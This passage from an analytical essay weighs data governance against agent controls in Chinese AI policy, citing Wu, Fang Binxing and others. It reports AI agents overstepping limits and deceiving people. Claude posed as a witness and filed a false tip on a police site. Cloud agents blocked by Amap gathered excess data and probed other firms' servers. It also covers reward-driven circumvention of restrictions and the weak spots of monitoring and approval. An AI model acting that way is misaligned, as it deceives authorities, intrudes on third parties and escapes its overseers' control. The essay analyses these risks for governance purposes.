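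Tang's own account points to the same weakness. He says the value of a token depends on how capable the model is and how well it suits the work, so the same number of tokens can be worth very different amounts. Qiu reports that AI in the agriculture ministry's field used a little over 240 million tokens in a year. At the March rate, the whole country uses that many in less than a fifth of a second, but this is not good evidence that farm data are almost worthless. Tokens are a sensible unit for billing the use of a model, but a poor measure of what a dataset contributes. Wu does not propose using them to measure that contribution in the report of his speech, and his preference for efficiency over volume is a reason not to.

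### Data governance and the behaviour of AI agents

Data governance can make AI safer. Access controls at a labelling company reduce leaks, a second check of the labels catches cracks missed the first time, and records of where data came from help a developer find poisoned files. But a model trained on well-governed data can still do things nobody wanted once it can act.

At the World AI Conference in July 2026, an executive of the hotel robot maker Yunji said that clients used to ask mainly whether data would leak, but now ask why the AI made a decision and whether they could trace a fault, according to 经济参考报's *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速* (2026).

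Chen and Wang describe an incident in which Claude, a model from the American AI company Anthropic, posed as a witness and submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude was carrying out an automated web-testing task at the time. Chen and Wang object that false reports take up the time of emergency services and detectives.

Chen and Wang also give a Chinese example, in which agents running on Tencent's cloud only had to look up directions in a park. When the map service Amap restricted their access, the agents collected more geographical data than the task required and probed other companies' servers for a way in.

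Claude could still have filled in the police form even if every record in these models' training data had been accurate, licensed and traceable. The agents in the park example had already met a data control, Amap's restriction, and looked for a way round it. Chen and Wang nevertheless treat such behaviour as a data-security problem, and propose lists of permitted sites, activity logs and automatic cut-offs for agents. These measures are sensible, but they control what software may do, and a company could comply with every rule on its training data without adopting any of them.

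Training data has some influence on how AI agents behave, so a developer could include many examples of agents that stop and ask when they meet a barrier. The National Data Administration's draft calls for datasets on planning and decision-making, which might contain such examples. However, the draft's quality standards concern structure, variety, accurate labels and suitability for models, so a dataset of agents evading restrictions could meet them all.

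In *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence*, Wu (2026) warns that autonomous agents may overstep their authority and act without human approval. This is his clearest statement of the risk, and it comes from an interview with China Economic Times that China Daily excerpted in March 2026. He lists it separately from the dangers that agents may absorb false information or leak private data, which are closer to data governance. He says it would then be very hard to decide who is liable, because the cause could lie in the model's training, the agent's tools or memory, or an ambiguous instruction.

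Most of his remedies concern what agents may do. An agent might have full permission for simple searches but face strict limits where money or privacy is involved. A log would record its decisions, its use of tools and changes to its memory. Users would start it on simple, low-risk tasks and give it more authority as their trust grew. They could also have it propose plans and leave the final decision to them. He also wants common protocols for agents that work together, and better rules on consent before an agent uses personal data.

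In the Philadelphia case, a permission to read websites but not submit forms would have blocked the tip if separate software had enforced it. A written instruction might not have been enough, since an agent can disregard it. A log could have shown afterwards how Claude came to send the tip, but would not have stopped it. Human approval is harder to rely on, because a person can check one plan carefully but will probably start clicking "yes" without checking when asked to approve hundreds of steps a day. Gradual authorisation also has a weakness, because good conduct on easy tasks is limited evidence of how an agent will behave on harder ones, where it meets more obstacles.

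Wu discussed attacks by AI agents at the Internet Security Conference in mid-2026. He said that agents can plan an intrusion, share information, attack through many entry points at once and learn from each attempt. Lai Qichun and Huang Xin (2026) report in *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* that he called for "active immunity", meaning defences that predict and block attacks instead of repairing the damage afterwards. He also wanted security companies to review agents during development, monitor them in operation and reassess them after each update. The same article quotes another engineer, Zhao Chunjiang, who divides the risks of AI systems into data, model, application and infrastructure layers, of which data governance deals directly with only the first.

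By November Wu had organised his proposals by stage of an agent's operation. He told Cui Shuang (2026), for *智能体安全互联有了自律公约*, that agents are harder to govern than ordinary apps because they learn, change and may call on other agents. He wanted checks before an agent runs, audits of its behaviour while it works, and tracing and evidence-gathering afterwards. He also wanted security tests and a system for monitoring threats. The article also covers a voluntary convention on agents that 20 organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, had just launched at the World Internet Conference. The convention calls for risk assessment, monitoring and emergency cut-offs.

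Fang Binxing, another member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, puts more weight on why agents break rules. As Song Yajuan (2026) reports in *如何给智能体划边界？*, Fang blames reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and is rewarded for good results. If the reward depends only on the result, a model that gets around a restriction and finishes the task scores higher than one that stops. Fang contrasts this with older training methods that he thinks keep a model to a proper process. He overstates the contrast, because developers can also penalize forbidden steps in reinforcement learning, though only the ones they detect.

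Fang's rules would let agents plan, improve themselves, use resources and call tools, but not rewrite their final goals, approve their own upgrades, keep expanding their resources or widen their own permissions. The limit on permissions is close to Wu's permission system. Wu names training as one possible cause of an agent's mistakes, but in the statements found he does not propose changing how developers reward models. His controls could stop an agent from submitting a false tip, but the next model might be just as likely to attempt it.
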